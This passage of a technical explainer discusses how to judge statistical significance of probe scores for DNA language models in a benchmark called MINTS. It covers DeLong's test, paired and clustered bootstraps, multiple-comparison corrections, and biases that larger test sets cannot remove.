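With a few hundred sequences or more, DeLong's test and the paired bootstrap usually agree closely. DeLong's test is faster and gives the same result every time. The bootstrap handles skewed differences better and also works for other measures, such as the MCC or the area under the precision-recall curve, for which the MINTS README gives intervals too. *Experience-driven rate modulation is reinstated during hippocampal replay*, a neuroscience study, used both methods and treated a bootstrapped difference as significant only if its 95% interval excluded zero.

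The choice between a paired and an unpaired test depends on whether both scores come from the same test sequences. *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* deals with a confound much like GC content, since patient and hospital details can predict a fracture. It used the paired version of DeLong's test to compare sets of predictors on the same patients, and the unpaired version to compare scores from different groups of patients. In MINTS, comparing the activation probe with GC content requires the paired version, and comparing the TATA task with the donor task requires the unpaired one. Standard software such as the R package *pROC* supports both.

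*Benchmarking DNA foundation models for genomic and genetic tasks* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2025) applied DeLong's test to five frozen models on 52 binary classification datasets. It also compared ways of pooling the token vectors. For DNABERT-2, mean pooling had a significantly higher AUROC (p < 0.01) than both a summary token and max pooling on 41 of the 52 datasets. This supports mean pooling for probes, although Feng and colleagues mainly used random forests.

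### Why overlapping intervals don't settle a difference

Without a paired interval, readers often check whether the two separate intervals overlap. If both classifiers' scores have a standard error of s, the separate 95% intervals stop overlapping only when the gap between the scores exceeds 3.92 s. The 95% interval for the difference excludes zero once the gap exceeds 2.77 s if the errors in the two scores are uncorrelated (r = 0), 1.96 s if r = 0.5, and 0.88 s if r = 0.9.

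Suppose two classifiers score 0.90 and 0.93, each with a standard error of 0.02, and the correlation between the scores is r = 0.9. The separate intervals, about 0.86 to 0.94 and 0.89 to 0.97, overlap for most of their length. The interval for the difference is 0.012 to 0.048, which excludes zero, so the second classifier is clearly better.

If two symmetric intervals don't overlap, the interval for the difference excludes zero whatever the value of r. For promoters without a TATA box, the GC-only interval from the formula ends at 0.9249 and the published interval for the probe starts at 0.9253. That gap is only 0.0004, but the difference between the two estimates is nearly four standard errors from zero with r = 0.5. For promoters with a TATA box, the intervals overlap, which alone doesn't show whether the difference excludes zero.

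### Other training sets and other seeds

The usual bootstrap keeps the probe fixed, so its interval describes one set of 768 weights and a constant. A probe trained on other promoters would have somewhat different weights and a different score. To include this variation, the researcher also resamples the training sequences with replacement, fits a new probe to each resampled set, and scores it on a resampled test set. With stored activations, this requires fitting a few hundred or a few thousand logistic regressions. Each resampled training set contains only about 63% of the original sequences, so the refitted probes will tend to score slightly lower, which makes their spread more informative than their mean.

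In the comparison with GC content, nearly all of this extra variation from retraining comes from the activation probe. The GC-only probe ranks sequences by their GC content, so retraining doesn't change its AUROC unless its weight changes sign. The extra variation should be largest on the TATA task, where the activation probe fits 769 parameters to 5,062 sequences, and it would make the interval for the TATA gap even wider.

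Large benchmarks usually repeat the whole procedure instead. Shi and colleagues report each linear probe's mean over ten random splits. To find models that are significantly worse than the best one, they use the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which checks whether paired differences consistently lean one way. On a task with only 203 sequences, HyenaDNA had the highest correlation with the measured values, at 0.60. DNABERT-2, at 0.53, was significantly worse, but Evo 2, at 0.51, was not. Evo 2's results presumably varied more from split to split, so the size of a gap alone doesn't show whether it is significant.

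Ten random splits of the same data share most of their training sequences, and many sequences appear in several test sets. A test that treats the ten score differences as independent will therefore tend to overstate certainty. The splits are better for showing how much the scores vary than for calculating an exact p-value.

Ledneva and colleagues average their probe scores over five fixed random seeds, and they train on one example, ten examples or the full data. Averaged over 40 models, the MCC was 0.106 with one example, 0.253 with ten and 0.488 with all the data. With one or ten examples, the scores should depend heavily on which ones the seed selects. A logistic regression on the full training set gives almost the same result with every seed, because the fit has a single best solution. If the test set also stays the same, close agreement between seeds is no evidence that the score would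 be similar on other sequences.

After their bootstrap on DNABERT-2, Tzanakakis and colleagues split the measured conditions into fitting, calibration and test sets in 100 new ways. The analysis with pairwise interactions did better in all 100, which is more convincing than the lopsided bootstrap interval alone.

### Related sequences

The bootstrap and DeLong's test both treat the test sequences as independent. But neighbouring or homologous sequences tend to get similar scores, so 212 sequences may carry only as much information as a much smaller number of unrelated ones. If the sequences come in groups of m, and the contributions of any two members of a group have a correlation of ρ, the variance grows by a factor of about

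1 + (m − 1) ρ

With groups of four and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 2.5 and the standard error increases by 58%.

A clustered bootstrap handles this by drawing whole groups with replacement. The groups can be gene families, clusters of similar sequences or chromosomes. The number of groups limits the precision. If the MINTS test set contains only chromosomes 20 and 21, as in the original benchmark, resampling by chromosome can only draw chromosome 20 twice, chromosome 21 twice, or one of each, which is too few outcomes for a useful interval. Resampling stretches of two million bases instead would give around 50 groups and still keep close neighbours together.

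A better design would hold out every chromosome in turn. The researcher trains the probe on the remaining chromosomes, computes the AUROC of the probe and of GC content on the held-out chromosome, and records the difference. Bootstrapping these differences gives an interval for their average, although the probes aren't fully independent because they share much of their training data. For the TATA task, this design would test on all 5,274 sequences instead of 212.

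The small test set is the main obstacle on that task. An 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 0.018 would require about 1,200 test sequences in each class if r = 0.5, or about 250 if r = 0.9. Testing the two classifiers on separate sets would require many more. Hanley and McNeil calculate that, with separate sets, detecting a difference between 0.900 and 0.925 takes 960 cases of each class per classifier, even with a more lenient one-sided test.

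Feng and colleagues tested whether frozen DNA models can recognise genetic variants that affect how a gene's RNA is processed or how active the gene is. They used three separate groups of held-out test chromosomes, and on the smaller datasets the scores depended strongly on the group. Several models had an average AUROC slightly below 0.5. A bootstrap within one group would not have revealed how much the scores varied between groups.

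The right unit to resample also depends on the claim. Tzanakakis and colleagues resampled stretches of DNA or batches to describe a single model, but whole models to describe a trend across 22 of them. In the 22-model analysis, removing a selected row increased the loss by a median of 0.88 percentage points more than removing a typical row from the same layer. The interval ran from 0.61 to 111.78 because the difference was very large in a few models and some bootstrap draws contained many of them. Using more DNA per model would not have narrowed that interval much.

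### Many comparisons and the best of many

A 95% interval for a difference wrongly excludes zero in one of 20 cases where the true difference is zero. Four tasks with five controls each give 20 comparisons. If these are independent and every true difference is zero, the chance of at least one such error is 64%.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error rate by the number of comparisons. For the gap over GC content on four tasks, 0.05 becomes 0.0125, and a difference must be at least 2.5 standard errors from zero instead of 1.96. The gap for promoters without a TATA box is 2.8 standard errors from zero even if r = 0, so it passes. Counting all 20 comparisons raises the threshold to 3.0, and the gap then passes only if r is above about 0.2.

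Feng and colleagues compare each of five models with the other four on 52 datasets, which makes 1,040 one-sided comparisons. At their threshold of 0.01, about ten would be significant even if all models were equally good. A threshold this strict helps, as does highlighting a model only if it beats at least two others. A single highlighted score is still weaker evidence than a pattern across many datasets, such as the advantage of mean pooling.

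Tzanakakis and colleagues say they did not correct for multiple comparisons. One of their correlations, between the size of a row's weights and the damage from removing it, had a p-value of 0.040. It was no longer significant when they halved the row instead of removing it, and it disappeared among the ten models that generate text. They don't treat it as a reliable predictor, which seems right.

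Picking the best result is another form of multiple comparison. Suppose a researcher probes all 12 layers, every layer has a true AUROC of 0.90, and each measured score has a standard error of 0.02, with errors independent across layers. The best of the 12 will score about 0.93 on average, and an ordinary bootstrap interval will be centred near that inflated score. Scores from neighbouring layers are correlated, so the real inflation would be smaller. Choosing the layer on separate validation data and using the test set only once avoids the problem.

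Judging by the README, which reports only layer 11, the MINTS probes avoid this problem. The activation patching has it, because its best head is the one with the highest of 144 averages, and the README mentions no check of that head on pairs outside the search.

### Errors that a larger test set doesn't reduce

Quadrupling the test set halves the standard error but does not change a bias shared by every sample. With a million promoters and a million negatives from the same sources, the interval around the probe's score would be extremely narrow, but GC content would still predict the label. The interval estimates the probe's score on more sequences from those sources, which would have the same confounds.

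Other data can give very different results. On a dataset of 300-base human promoters with a TATA box, Feng and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.765 for frozen DNABERT-2 activations. The MINTS interval for its own TATA task has a lower end of 0.875. Feng and colleagues used a random forest and probably different negatives, so the two results don't contradict each other. But the scores for these two versions of the task differ by 0.15, about four times the distance from the MINTS score to either end of its interval.

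A narrow bootstrap interval also doesn't rule out a programming error. In MINTS, DNABERT-2 leads the smaller Nucleotide Transformer on splice donors by 0.3259, about 27 standard errors from zero even with r = 0. Feng and colleagues obtained a donor score for DNABERT-2 close to the one in MINTS, 0.906 against 0.895. But their Nucleotide Transformer, a version with 500 million parameters, scored 0.820, while the one in MINTS scored 0.570. If the suspected fault in the MINTS code for the Nucleotide Transformer is real, every bootstrap draw contains the same faulty scores, so the paired interval still excludes zero by a wide margin.
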